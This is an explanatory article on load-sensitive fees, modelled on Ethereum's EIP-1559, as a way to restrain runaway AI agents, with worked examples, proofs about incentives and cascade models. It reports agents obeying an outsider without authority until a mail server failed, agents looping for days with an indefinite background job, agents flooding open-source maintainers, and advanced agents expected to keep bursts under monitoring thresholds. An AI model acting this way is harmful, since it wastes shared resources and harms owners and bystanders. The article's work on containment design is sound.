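# Fees that rise with load as a brake on runaway AI agents

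## What a load-sensitive fee is and what it is meant to stop

A load-sensitive fee is a charge on each use of a shared system that rises when the system is busier than intended and falls when it is quieter. Road tolls that go up at rush hour are a familiar example. Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can pay to run small programs, has set the compulsory part of its transaction fee this way since 2021, under a rule called EIP-1559. Some researchers now want similar charges for AI agents.

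Here, an agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as tool calls, messages or purchases without a person approving each one. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and normally pays its bills. The operator runs the shared system and decides which actions it accepts. On a blockchain, the operator is the miner or validator who assembles the next batch of transactions.

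The case for charging starts from the low cost to an agent of each extra action. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives the example of job applications. If an agent can write a tailored cover letter for next to nothing, each applicant has good reason to send hundreds, and employers have to screen them all.

### Spam, resource grabs and cascades

Spam is a large number of requests that are each worth little. Open-source software projects received a lot of it in 2026. Outsiders contribute to these projects by opening pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer has to review before accepting. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes one account that opened 12 pull requests to the database engine Apache DataFusion in under three hours. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October.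 Lamb, who reviews code there, thinks that short prompts to coding agents produced most of the new ones, and that creating them took far less effort than reviewing them. Other projects had the same problem. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests that maintainers flagged as AI "slop" rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, and that maintainers rarely merged them. These projects ran short of reviewers' attention, which measurements of server load don't capture.

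In a resource grab, one party takes so much of a shared capacity that others go without. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a small example from an experiment with live agents that had access to email, chat and files. A researcher playing an outsider with no authority over the agents asked two of them to keep a record of every exchange with her. She then sent about ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the mail server stopped providing service. Nobody had warned the owner that the storage was filling up. If there had been a fee on the agents' storage, their owner would have paid it, whereas a fee on incoming mail would have been paid by the outsider who caused the load.

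A cascade is a chain in which actions set off further actions. In another of the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's chat messages and add a follow-up question each time. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which model providers meter use. One of them also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. A cascade can grow without limit if its reproduction number, the average number of further actions that one action sets off, is above 1. Here each message produced roughly one reply, so the reproduction number was about 1 and the chain neither died out nor grew. The agents used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, which is far too little to make a shared system busy, so a fee that responds only to load would not have changed.

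Cascades also start from ordinary programming mistakes. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 repositories of agent code and confirmed 68 endless-loop failures in 47 projects. In one of them, the program keeps calling a language model as long as each reply includes a request for another web search, and it adds each exchange to the history it sends with the next call. The code doesn't limit the number of calls, and each one uses more tokens than the last because the history grows. Under one per cent of the repositories had such a failure, but the scanner finds only loops visible in the source code.

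### Charging for harm to others

In economics, an externality is a cost that an actor imposes on others and does not pay. The classic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to that cost, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Shahidi and colleagues see the same logic in services that already charge agents per request.

Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, worked out the idea for a single queue at one service point, where customers arrive at random. Every customer gets the same reward from being served and has the same cost per minute of waiting. A new customer sees how long the queue is and either joins or leaves.

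Suppose the reward is worth ten average service times of waiting. A newcomer will then join as long as the queue, counting herself, is no longer than ten, because she at least breaks even. She ignores the later arrivals who will wait longer because she is there. If customers arrive on average as fast as the server can deal with them, the best maximum length for everyone taken together is four, by Naor's figures. A toll worth six service times of waiting keeps the queue to that length, because the fourth person in line just breaks even and the fifth goes away.

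Naor pointed out that an administrative rule capping the queue at four would have the same effect, and showed that a toll collector who wants only revenue will tend to charge too much. In this example the collector would charge eight and let two people queue. By Naor's formulas, that is still better than having no toll. On a scale where the best toll yields a total gain of 6, the collector's toll yields about 5.7 and free entry 4.1. But Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, found that once customers differ in how much they mind waiting, the revenue-maximising toll can be above, equal to or below the best one.

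A load-sensitive fee reduces load only if users respond to a higher price by using less. Price elasticity is the percentage change in use that follows a one per cent change in price, and it can vary a lot along a single demand curve. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Roughgarden, 2020) illustrates demand with a straight line, on which users want 30 million units of computation per block at a price of zero and 150,000 fewer for each one-unit rise in price. A one per cent price increase cuts use by about 0.1 per cent at a price of 20 and by 1.4 per cent at a price of 117. An agent stuck in a loop has an elasticity of zero unless its code checks the price, so it will go on making calls at any fee until the money runs out.

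### The Ethereum rule, worked for an agent platform

Ethereum sets a target size for each block of transactions and allows blocks up to twice that size. The compulsory part of the fee, the base fee, depends only on the base fee and the size of the block before:

new fee = old fee × (1 + 1/8 × (load − target) / target)

The fee stays the same after a block that is exactly on target, rises by 12.5 per cent after a full block, and falls by 12.5 per cent after an empty one.

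A platform that sells tool calls to agents might have a target load of 1,000 calls per second and a maximum of 2,000. It recalculates the fee every ten seconds, starting from $1.00 per thousand calls. In the second interval below, load is 1,500 calls per second, which is 50 per cent above the target. The fee for the third interval therefore rises by an eighth of that percentage, or 6.25 per cent.

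| Interval | Fee per 1,000 calls | Load (calls per second) | Change for next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.000 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | $1.000 | 1,500 | +6.25% |
| 3 | $1.063 | 2,000 | +12.5% |
| 4 | $1.195 | 2,000 | +12.5% |
| 5 | $1.345 | 1,200 | +2.5% |
| 6 | $1.378 | 600 | −5% |
| 7 | $1.309 | 0 | −12.5% |
| 8 | $1.146 | | |

The fee lags behind load. Agents that flooded the platform in intervals 3 and 4 paid at most 20 per cent over the starting price, and the fee was still rising in interval 5, after load had peaked. The rule gets its force from compounding. Six full intervals in a row double the fee, and twenty multiply it by more than ten. When the rule was under discussion for Ethereum, twenty blocks took a little over four minutes, and the *EIP 1559 FAQ*, an explainer from that time, estimated that heavy load could not realistically last much longer than five minutes. Ethereum's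 documentation page *Gas and fees* gives a longer example, in which a fee that starts at 0.1 passes 10,000 by the hundredth block if nearly every block is full.

The fraction 1/8 is a design choice, and Roughgarden calls the update rule "somewhat arbitrary". On Base, a cheaper blockchain built on top of Ethereum, the fee can rise by at most 0.4 per cent per block, so doubling it takes 174 full blocks. Base also has a price floor, a minimum charge that applies even when there is spare capacity. The designer of an agent platform would have to choose both the maximum rise and the interval between updates. Ten seconds is a long interval for software that can make thousands of calls per second.

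This rule differs from a Pigouvian tax because the operator measures load rather than harm. The fee settles at whatever price keeps use near the target, and that price matches the harm done by one more action only if the operator happened to pick the right target. During a long spike, users with large budgets can push the fee far above the damage an extra call does. When the system is below target, users pay almost nothing to send worthless requests.

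### Tips, fee caps and burning

An Ethereum user also attaches a tip and a fee cap to each transaction. The tip is an optional payment to the operator to admit the transaction sooner or place it better. The fee cap is the most the user will pay in total. In Roughgarden's example, the base fee is 100. A user with a tip of 4 and a cap of 200 pays 104. A user with a tip of 10 and a cap of 105 pays 105, so the operator receives 5 instead of 10. If the base fee exceeds a user's cap, the operator cannot include the transaction.

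In calm periods, a small tip is enough. When more users are willing to pay the base fee than the system can handle, operators take the highest tips first, so users temporarily go back to bidding against each other instead of paying a posted price. For agents, the fee cap may be more useful than the tip. The principal sets the cap once, and calls stop getting through when the fee exceeds it, which makes even a badly written program respond somewhat to price.

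Ethereum destroys, or "burns", the base fee instead of paying it to the operator. If operators received the fee, they could quietly refund part of it to favoured users in an off-platform agreement, making the official price largely meaningless. They could also fill the system with dummy requests at no cost, since they would be paying the fees to themselves. Roughgarden proved that, with burning, the rule is incentive-compatible under certain conditions, meaning that no participant gains by departing from the intended behaviour. A company that bills in dollars cannot burn them, but Roughgarden's informal argument requires only that the operator who admits the transactions not receive the revenue, so a platform could send it to a third party.

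### Rate limits, quotas and circuit breakers

Operators have other ways to restrain agents. A rate limit sets how many actions an account may take in a given period. A quota sets a total amount, such as a monthly allowance of tokens or a share of a server's memory. A circuit breaker slows or stops activity across a system when a warning sign appears, as stock exchanges halt trading after prices fall sharply. All of these can work as hard caps, which are limits that users can't exceed by paying more.

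A fee turns away only users who will not pay it, so the operator does not have to judge whose work matters more. An agent with an urgent job pays, while one polling a price list for the thousandth time waits. For the same reason, a fee is weak against a principal who is rich or is not watching the bill. Rate limits usually apply per account, and the same person can open more accounts, as Shahidi and colleagues observe of bans. Under a per-call fee, a user saves nothing by splitting a thousand calls across fifty accounts.

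Ethereum combines the fee with hard caps, including a maximum block size. Each transaction also has a limit on the computation it may use, and *Gas and fees* gives accidental or hostile infinite loops as the reason. When a program hits its limit, it stops and the network undoes its changes, but the user still pays for the work. So on Ethereum a prepaid budget ends a runaway program, and it would do so even if the base fee never changed. Agent frameworks have similar controls in turn limits, timeouts and spending budgets, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out or put them where they do not cover the loop.

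### Forerunners

The idea of charging machines for congestion is older than Ethereum. In 1993 the economists Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and Hal Varian proposed a "smart market" for the internet. Every packet of data would carry a bid, and the network would admit packets whose bids exceeded a cutoff that changed from minute to minute with congestion. Senders would pay the cutoff rather than their own bids, and they would pay nothing when the network was empty.

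Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1998), at Dartmouth College, came closer to the problem of runaway agents in *Market-based Resource Control for Mobile Agents*. They described a system for programs that moved from computer to computer under their own control, and they wanted to keep those programs from "circulating forever". Each program carried a finite sum of electronic cash, had to buy processor time, memory and everything else it used, and could not run once its cash was gone. The researchers preferred auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. When they simulated eight programs competing for one resource, waiting times rose steeply from the highest-spending program to the lowest, and the poorest program left the market after a few transactions. They conceded that the auction favoured wealthy users too much.

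### The Google DeepMind proposals

In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit recent case for charging AI agents. They consider the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade and delegate, none of which has all the skills. They propose confining such agents to controlled markets and using the market's rules as a layer of defence. Four of their suggestions are charges or similar to charges.

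One proposal is a fee for adding data to a shared database. A program would calculate the fee from how closely the new entry resembles existing data, so an agent submitting text that is 95 per cent redundant would pay a lot, and an agent with new and verifiable information would pay little. To deter spam in the form of brute-force haggling or rapid-fire polling, Tomašev and colleagues suggest micro-taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on financial transaction taxes. If monitoring detects a dangerous surge, the market could automatically raise transaction costs for unusually fast agents or limit their rate. In an emergency, it could raise the deposit required for every interaction to a prohibitive level, which would freeze the market.

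These proposals differ considerably from Ethereum's rule. The data fee depends on redundancy, so it would apply whether or not the system was busy, and it targets the harm more directly than a fee based on the number of requests. The micro-tax, as described, need not vary with load. The emergency deposit is a circuit breaker that works by requiring money. Only the surcharge on fast agents resembles a load-sensitive fee, and it applies to particular agents or parts of the market, whereas Ethereum charges everyone the same base fee. Tomašev and colleagues also want the triggers for intervention hidden, because they expect advanced agents to keep their bursts just under any fixed threshold. Ethereum, by contrast, publishes its formula so that users can predict the next fee and plan around it.

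Tomašev and colleagues do not test any of this. They write that micro-taxes are "not without risks or downsides", but do not list any. They also say that pricing the true cost of complex actions in advance may be beyond current capabilities, and that many of the measures are not yet fully developed.

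## Proofs about who gains by cheating

The Google DeepMind proposals come without proofs, but Ethereum's fee rule has several. They address only whether anyone who uses or runs the system can gain by departing from the behaviour its designers intended. Roughgarden, a computer scientist at Columbia University, worked out a formal answer in 2020, while Ethereum's community was still arguing about the change. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021) restated the results in a more general form two weeks after the rule took effect.

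### The model

Roughgarden looks at a single block with limited room. Each user has one transaction and a private value for it, which is the most they would pay to have it in this block. A user gains that value minus the price if the transaction gets in, and nothing otherwise.

The operator chooses which transactions to include. It can leave out real ones and add fake ones that nobody can tell apart from them. It earns the share of the fees that the rules assign to it, minus a small handling cost for each transaction. Roughgarden calls an operator "myopic" if it cares only about its earnings from the current block.

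Once the operator has picked the transactions, the blockchain's software computes what each user pays and how much of that money to burn. The operator cannot alter the result.

### Bidding the true value

Before 2021, Ethereum's users paid whatever they bid, and the operator took the highest bids. Your best bid in such an auction depends on what everyone else bids. Suppose a block has room for one transaction, yours is worth 10 to you, and all other users bid three quarters of their values. If the highest value among the other users is 10, you should bid 7.51, and if it is 8, you should bid 6.01. You don't know that value, so you have to guess how much to bid.

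With a base fee, users don't have to guess what others will bid. Suppose the fee is 100 and the operator's handling cost is 2. A user who values a transaction at 130 sets a fee cap of 130 and a tip of 2, pays 102 and gains 28. A bigger tip would only raise the price, and a cap below 102 would keep the transaction out and lose the user that gain. A user who values a transaction at 90 also bids truthfully, with a cap of 90, and stays out, because getting in would mean paying 102 for something worth 90.

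The argument holds only if the block has room for everyone willing to pay 102. When it does not, Roughgarden calls the base fee "excessively low". In one of his examples, the base fee is 33.33 and demand jumps from 12.5 million units of computation per block to about 29 million, while a block holds at most 25 million. Five full blocks pass before the fee rises enough to bring demand under the maximum. Until then, users outbid each other with tips, and the best tip again depends on what rivals offer.

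Such moments are fairly rare on Ethereum. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, counted 5,840 full blocks among the 256,595 produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024, or about 2.3 per cent. This rarity is less reassuring for a platform worried about floods of agents, because a flood is the kind of sudden jump during which the guarantee no longer holds.

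Roughgarden's proof also requires that nobody bids more than their true value. If enough users overbid, they can fill the block even when the base fee is high enough to prevent this if everyone bid their true value. An agent would overbid if its principal left its fee cap at an enormous default.

### Keeping a short-sighted operator honest

Some well-known auctions reward an operator that cheats. For example, a block might have three places and a rule that every winner pays the lowest winning bid. If the top bids are 10, 8 and 3, an honest operator collects 3 from each winner, or 9 in total. If it replaces the lowest bid with a fake bid of 8, the two remaining users pay 8 each and it collects 16. The operator pays itself for the fake bid.

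This trick works because one user's payment depends on someone else's bid. Under Ethereum's rule, a user's payment depends only on their own bid and a base fee that earlier blocks have fixed. A fake transaction therefore raises nobody's payment. It also costs the operator 102 if the base fee is 100 and the handling cost is 2. Leaving out a real transaction forfeits its tip. So a myopic operator earns most by adding no fakes and admitting the transactions with the highest tips, as the designers intended.

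### Off-platform agreements and the need to burn

Operators and users might also cheat together. Roughgarden tests for this by adding up the gains of the operator and all the users. Payments between them cancel out, so the total is the value of the admitted transactions minus the handling costs and the money burned. An off-platform agreement is worth making only if it increases that total.

Under Ethereum's rule, a block producer and users cannot gain by making a private deal. The base fee burned on each transaction is fixed before anyone bids, so the group can avoid it only by leaving the transaction out. The group does best by including the transactions whose value most exceeds the base fee plus handling cost, and users can already bring that about without a deal by tipping in proportion to the excess.

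A burn that depends on current bids gives users a reason to hide their bids. In a pay-your-bid auction that burns half of each payment, for example, a user who would have bid 100 can bid zero on the record and pay the operator 75 in private. The operator gets 75 instead of 50, the user saves 25, and nothing is burned.

Now suppose that Ethereum kept its base fee of 100 but gave the money to the operator. A user who values a transaction at 60 should stay out. Instead, the user pays 100 on the record and the operator secretly returns 50. The user has paid 50 for something worth 60, and the operator has earned 50 from a transaction it would otherwise have lost. Any transaction worth more than its handling cost can get in this way, so the base fee no longer keeps anyone out, and the system is again a pay-your-bid auction. The record shows full blocks of users apparently paying the full fee, so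 the rule keeps raising the official fee, with no effect on load.

Burning the fee prevents this because the pair would have to destroy 100 to obtain something worth 60. A partial burn is only proportionally effective. Burning half the fee is equivalent to burning all of a fee half as large, so the official fee would settle at about twice its level under a full burn.

Ethereum could share the load-based fees equally among the operators of later blocks instead of burning them or sending them to a third party. Roughgarden suggests spreading them over many blocks, perhaps a thousand. If the next operator received them all, one block with unusually high fees could tempt other operators to fight over who collects them.

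### The tipless variant

Roughgarden also analysed a version in which the rules fix the tip at roughly the handling cost and users state only a fee cap. When demand jumps, users cannot outbid each other, so stating their true value is still their best strategy. The operator fills the block from those willing to pay, regardless of how much more some would have paid.

The rule is instead vulnerable to collusion. A user who values a place at 500 may lose it to one who values it at 110, and will then want to pay the operator privately. Roughgarden also found that a single user can coordinate bids across several transactions to exploit how the rule breaks ties. This matters for agents because one principal running many of them is in the same position.

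His results for six designs are as follows.

| Design | Is truthful bidding best for users? | Does a myopic operator follow the rules? | Are off-platform agreements pointless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay your bid, operator keeps the money | no | yes | yes |
| Everyone pays the lowest winning bid | almost | no | almost |
| Pay your bid, part or all burned | no | yes | no |
| Burned base fee with free tips (Ethereum) | except in demand spikes | yes | yes |
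| Base fee partly or wholly kept by the operator | except in demand spikes | yes | no |
| Burned base fee with a fixed tip | yes | yes | except in demand spikes |

### Why no rule does everything

No row of the table has a plain "yes" in every column, and Roughgarden conjectured that none could. Chung and Shi (2021) proved a version of this in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*. They asked whether the operator and one user can gain by cheating together, at the expense of either the system or other users. They showed that when blocks have limited room, the only rule that prevents such gains and also makes truthful bidding each user's best strategy is one that never admits anything. This holds even if the rule may draw winners at random.

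The first step is to show that the operator must earn nothing. If truthful bidding is best, a user who changes her bid without affecting whether she gets in does not change her price either. So if the change raised the operator's revenue, she and the operator could agree to it and split the gain. Revenue also cannot jump at the bid where she starts to get in, because a user whose value is just beside that point would lose almost nothing by crossing it, and the two could again split the gain. If every bid is then lowered to zero, one at a time, revenue never changes. It is zero at the end, so it was zero at the start.

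The next step uses the block's limited space. Suppose a transaction gets in with a bid of 50, and more users with values of 51 arrive than the block can hold. At least one of them is left out. The operator tells her to bid 50, puts her in the original bidder's place and ignores the rest of the crowd. She pays at most 50 for something worth 51 to her, and the operator loses nothing because it earns nothing in any case.

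A designer could try to relax the assumptions. Chung and Shi study one block in isolation, allow binding side deals, and assume a fake or inflated bid costs nothing unless it gets into the block. In practice, a bid left out of one block may get into a later one, where its sender has to pay. Counting part of that cost lets them build a rule with all three properties, but it wastes capacity. The rule draws winners at random from the highest bids, and it admits fewer of them when cheating is cheaper or the possible coalition is larger. If cheaters bear half of the worst-case cost and up to five users may collude with the operator, the rule admits 8 of 80 eligible transactions.

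Roughgarden's own test of collusion is easier to pass, because a rule fails it only if the operator and all users together can take money from the system. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, showed that the two tests differ and proved that, for a block with a single place and no random draws, only the useless rule passes Roughgarden's test along with the other two. Chung and colleagues independently settled his question for any finite block size, with or without randomness, for rules under which users are meant to bid their true values. The designer of an agent platform with limited capacity likewise has to decide which guarantee to give up when demand spikes.

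### Operators who plan ahead

A myopic operator never gives up income now to earn more later. Roughgarden explored what a patient one could do by imagining a single operator that assembles every block and maximises its revenue over thousands of blocks, with demand constant and known.

Suppose users want 20 million units per block at a price of zero, and 150,000 fewer for each one-unit rise in price. At a price of 50, they buy the target of 12.5 million units. A monopoly operator earns more by selling 10 million at 66.67, and Ethereum's rule does not prevent this. The operator first publishes empty blocks until the base fee is close to zero; 35 in a row cut it by 99 per cent. It then sells 10 million units per block, which is below the target, so the base fee never recovers. Users pay the 66.67 almost entirely as tips, and almost nothing is burned.

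A coalition with 51 per cent of the computing power that then secured Ethereum could do the same by refusing to build on anyone else's blocks. Roughgarden doubted that such a coalition would last, because each member would earn more by filling its own blocks while the others kept the base fee down. In 2021 he could cite no persistent, harmful collusion by operators on Bitcoin or Ethereum.

Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023), in *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, found that an operator can profit from manipulating the base fee alone, with far less than half of the blocks. If the base fee is 100 and the usual tip is 4, an honest operator earns 4 per unit in each of its blocks. A cheating operator leaves a block empty and earns nothing from it, but the base fee drops to 87.5. If it is also chosen to produce the next block, it fills that block only to the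 target, which keeps the fee down. Azouvi and colleagues assume that users then offer most of the saving as a higher tip, so the operator earns 14.5 per unit for as long as its run of blocks lasts. Cheating pays if the operator's chance of being chosen for the next block exceeds 4 divided by 14.5, or about 28 per cent. At the time, one entity held over 30 per cent of the stake that determines those chances.

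On the same figures, once an operator with 30 per cent has pushed the fee down, another with about 22 per cent can gain by keeping it there, even without an agreement. This result holds only if a completely full block would bring the second operator little extra, but it weakens Roughgarden's expectation that rivals would undo the manipulation. A user can also start the process by bribing the current operator to leave its block empty. With these numbers, the bribe is profitable for anyone whose transactions fill about a third of a target-size block, as long as other users are slow to raise their tips.

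Ethereum's operators also learn their turns at least 32 blocks ahead. An operator that knows it has two blocks in a row can compare the 14.5 it would earn by cheating with the 8 it would earn honestly, and its overall share no longer matters. Apart from the bribery case, these results depend on users offering higher tips as soon as the base fee drops. Software agents could follow the fee that closely, though few people would do so by hand.

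As a remedy, Azouvi and colleagues propose calculating the fee from a weighted average of past blocks, with the most weight on the latest. In one version, an empty block lowers the fee by 6.25 per cent instead of 12.5, and simulations showed that manipulation became much less profitable. The fee also reacts slightly more slowly to a real surge. By their formula, it takes seven full blocks to double instead of six. A plain average of the last two blocks would make the problem worse, because the empty block would hold the fee down for an extra round.

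### When one company runs the platform

A company that runs a platform for agents usually admits every action itself, keeps the revenue and can offer any customer a private discount. It is permanently in the position of Roughgarden's single operator, and the three guarantees don't hold equally well there.

The result on truthful bidding holds up best, because users do not care who receives their money. If the company announces the fee for each interval in advance and has room for everyone willing to pay it, a principal does best by setting the cap at what the action is worth. Roughgarden notes that this also holds for a user with many transactions, as long as the value of each does not depend on the others. Agents' work often fails to meet that condition. A job that needs 200 tool calls may be worth nothing if it stops after 150, so the right cap for the next call depends on how many have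 already gone through. A principal large enough to affect the load can also submit less work in one interval to lower the fee in the next.

The first premise of the guarantee about the operator is that software outside the operator's control computes the payments, as on Ethereum. This does not hold for a company that writes its own formula, measures its own load and sends the bills. Even if the company published the formula and followed it, it could invent traffic, paying only to handle the fake calls. With the demand line above, it could raise the fee to 66.67, serve 10 million units of real demand and add 2.5 million of its own. Load would then be exactly on target, so the formula would leave the fee unchanged, and revenue would be about 7 per cent higher than at the price of 50 it would charge without the fake calls. Customers who see only the price could not detect this, though an auditor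 with access to the raw logs might.

For restraining agents, an inflated fee may be a smaller problem than a discount, because it reduces load while a discount increases it. A company that keeps the fee has the same reason as the operator in the refund example to make a deal with any customer who will cover the handling cost, and customers with the most traffic are best placed to bargain. The official fee could then triple during a surge while the largest fleets of agents kept paying a flat contract price.

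Unlike an individual blockchain operator, a company that serves all the traffic has an incentive to avoid giving away too much capacity, because it loses business when congestion annoys its customers. That incentive does not protect people outside the platform, such as the open-source maintainers who receive the pull requests its agents write.

Sending the fee revenue to an independent body would restore part of the protection. The company would then have to fund any discount itself. If the fee is 100 and it lets in a customer who will pay 60, it loses at least 40. Sharing the money among future operators would not work, because the next operator is the same company. The independent body would also need its own meter, because the company can let calls through without recording them. Ethereum avoids this problem because its other participants reject a block that does not pay the base fee.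 The company could also imitate the empty-block strategy by restricting admissions until the official fee falls towards zero, and then charge customers under another name.

### Honest bids for harmful actions

Proofs of incentive compatibility cover honest bidding and the operator's conduct, but they do not show that the total load is safe. Roughgarden takes the maximum block size as given, and his theorems would still hold if that size were twice what the machines could handle.

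It also does not show that the admitted actions are harmless. If the fee is 100, someone willing to pay 500 to post junk does best by bidding truthfully, and the rule correctly lets the junk in. In their positive results, Chung and Shi assume that a user's gain depends only on the price and on whether that user's own transaction gets in, which leaves out the effects of other people's transactions (externalities).

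Incentive compatibility even allows bidders to harm each other. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (Zhang, Park and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The runner-up can raise her bid to just below the winner's. She still loses and pays nothing, but the winner pays more. The paper proposes a further requirement that nobody should be able to hurt an honest participant without also hurting themselves.

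There is a proof that when one operator assembles the block and room is limited, no rule can secure truthful bidding, an honest operator, positive revenue for the operator, and protection against the operator colluding with a single user all at once. Any three of the four are possible together. In the model, harm means a worse price or a lost place in the block. A maintainer who has to read a dozen machine-written pull requests has placed no bid, so the model does not include them.

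## Models of floods and cascades, and the case for hard caps

The theorems about honest bidding take the amount of load as given. Predicting how much load a fee lets through requires tracking the price and the traffic over time. Simple models can do this for floods, resource grabs and cascades, provided that someone compares the fee with what each action is worth, which many agents do not do.

### What a flood costs

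Under Ethereum's rule, every full block multiplies the base fee by 9/8, so after n full blocks in a row the fee is (9/8)^n times its starting level. Someone who keeps the blocks full pays the starting fee in the first block, 9/8 of it in the second, and so on. Adding up the payments gives

total cost = starting fee × block size × 8 × ((9/8)^n − 1)

Roughgarden calculated what a flood would cost a group of miners that fills every block with its own transactions. The base fee starts at 1 gwei, a billionth of an ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), per unit of computation, and a block holds up to 25 million units. Five minutes of full blocks, or about twenty blocks, would cost about 1.9 ETH, roughly $1,100 at the exchange rate he used. Thirty minutes would cost about 275,000 ETH, or roughly $165 million. According to the security firm Sigma Prime, the block limit had reached 60 million units by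 Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade in late 2025. At that limit, filling the same number of blocks would cost 2.4 times as much.

The last six of the flood's 120 blocks cost about as much as the other 114 together, so ten times the budget buys the attacker only about twenty more blocks, or less than five extra minutes. If the fee starts a tenth as high, the same budget also lasts about twenty blocks longer, which is a good reason to have a price floor.

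The fee gives the least protection in the first few minutes of a flood. Roughgarden thought that a five-minute flood would do Ethereum little harm, because blocks then arrived at random intervals and the network already had to cope with short spells of double load. An agent platform may be less able to absorb one. Roughgarden suggests deciding what a flood of a given length ought to cost, then setting the maximum rise per block to match. By the formula above, making the twenty-block flood ten times as expensive would require increasing the maximum rise from 12.5 to about 32 per cent, which would also make the fee swing much more in response to harmless bursts.

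A flood also raises the price enough to shut out other users. After thirty minutes, the base fee is more than a million times its starting level, and it would take 106 blocks to come back down even if all of them were empty. That may suit an attacker who wants to deny service to others, and one who is spending stolen money has little reason to worry about the bill. These costs also don't apply to spam that earns money, such as speculative trades by bots, which continues until the fee uses up the expected profit.

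### Resource grabs at the target load

A party can take most of a system's capacity without flooding it. Take the platform from earlier, with a target load of 1,000 calls per second and a fee of $1.00 per thousand calls. Suppose its customers would make 2,000 calls per second if calls were free, and 10 fewer for each cent added to the fee, so that they make 1,000 at $1.00. Then a new firm arrives, wanting 600 calls per second at almost any price. Load jumps to 1,600, and the fee rises until the other customers cut back to 400, at $1.60. Load is then back on target and the fee stops rising.

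The firm now holds 60 per cent of the platform for 96 cents a second, or about $3,500 an hour, and can keep it for a year at that price. It could have the whole platform for $7,200 an hour. If it tried to hold the load at 2,000 calls per second instead, the fee would double every minute.

The firm may not cause the fee to rise. If it starts at night and uses only the capacity that other customers leave idle, load never goes above the target and the fee doesn't rise. The fee goes up in the morning, when the other customers return, and they pay the higher price too.

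Prices are meant to cause such displacement when the firm's calls are worth more than the ones they replace. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. The economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with equal rations in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective* (1977). He found that prices are better at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when people's wants differ widely or their incomes are fairly equal. Budgets are very unequal on a platform shared by a bank's fleet of agents and a volunteer's single agent, which strengthens the case for rationing.

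The operator could try to base the fee on more than total load. Ethereum's formula uses only the total computation in the previous block, and Roughgarden doubts that it could safely use anything else. In his example, if the fee rose when tips were high, users and operators would keep it down by paying tips privately and recording tips of zero. To base the fee on each buyer's share of the load, the operator would have to know which accounts belong to the same buyer.

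### Cascades and the reproduction number

If a cascade has a reproduction number of R, one action leads on average to R actions in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. So when R is close to 1, a small reduction in R greatly reduces the total.

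A fee lowers R by making some of the follow-up actions not worth their cost. As an illustration, suppose that every action suggests three more. Their values differ and follow an exponential distribution with mean v, which means that many are worth little and a few are worth a lot. An agent carries out a suggestion only if it is worth more than the fee. The share that passes this test is exp(−fee/v), so

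R = 3 × exp(−fee/v)

| Fee | Share of suggestions carried out | R | Expected total actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | no limit |
| 0.5v | 61% | 1.82 | no limit |
| 1.0v | 37% | 1.10 | no limit |
| 1.2v | 30% | 0.90 | 10.4 |
| 1.5v | 22% | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 2.0v | 14% | 0.41 | 1.7 |

R falls below 1 once the fee exceeds about 1.1v, slightly more than the average suggestion is worth. At that fee, agents drop the least valuable two thirds of the suggestions, which account for only about 30 per cent of the total value.

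The result depends on agents checking the price. If a fifth of the suggestions go ahead whatever the fee, because the code that handles them doesn't check it, the fee has to exceed about 1.8v to bring R below 1. If a third or more go ahead regardless, no fee is high enough, and the cascade continues until budgets run out or something else stops it.

A load-sensitive fee also doesn't tend to settle above the critical level, because it responds only to load. If a cascade makes up most of the traffic, a steady load means an R of about 1, so the fee stops rising once the cascade stops growing. If the cascade then shrinks and load drops below the target, the fee falls and R goes back above 1. In the illustration, a price floor of 1.2v would let the cascade die out but also block useful work when the platform was nearly idle.

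Delay is a bigger problem. Suppose each generation takes one second and the first price change comes after 12 seconds, the current time between Ethereum blocks. If the fee starts close to zero, the twelfth generation has 3^12 = 531,441 actions, and the cascade has produced about 800,000 actions in total before the price first changes.

Updating the fee more often helps, but not enough. If the fee starts at 0.1v and rises by the full 12.5 per cent every second from the beginning, R falls below 1 only after 21 increases, and by then the cascade is running at about 1.8 million actions per second.

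On a real platform, the cascade would hit a capacity limit long before that. If the platform accepts at most 2,000 calls per second, the seventh generation, with 2,187 actions, exceeds the limit. The platform then rejects the excess while the fee rises. At one increase every 12 seconds, the fee takes more than four minutes to climb from 0.1v to 1.1v, and the platform handles about half a million calls in that time. Without the limit, the cascade would overwhelm the platform in the first few seconds.

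### Agents that create agents

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies the mathematics of cascades to agents that create sub-agents, which can create their own. In this model, every sub-agent starts in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent it from causing a specified catastrophe. It can reason, read the data for its task and create more sandboxed sub-agents. Some sub-agents later receive authority to do things that cannot be undone, such as deploying code or using a secret key.

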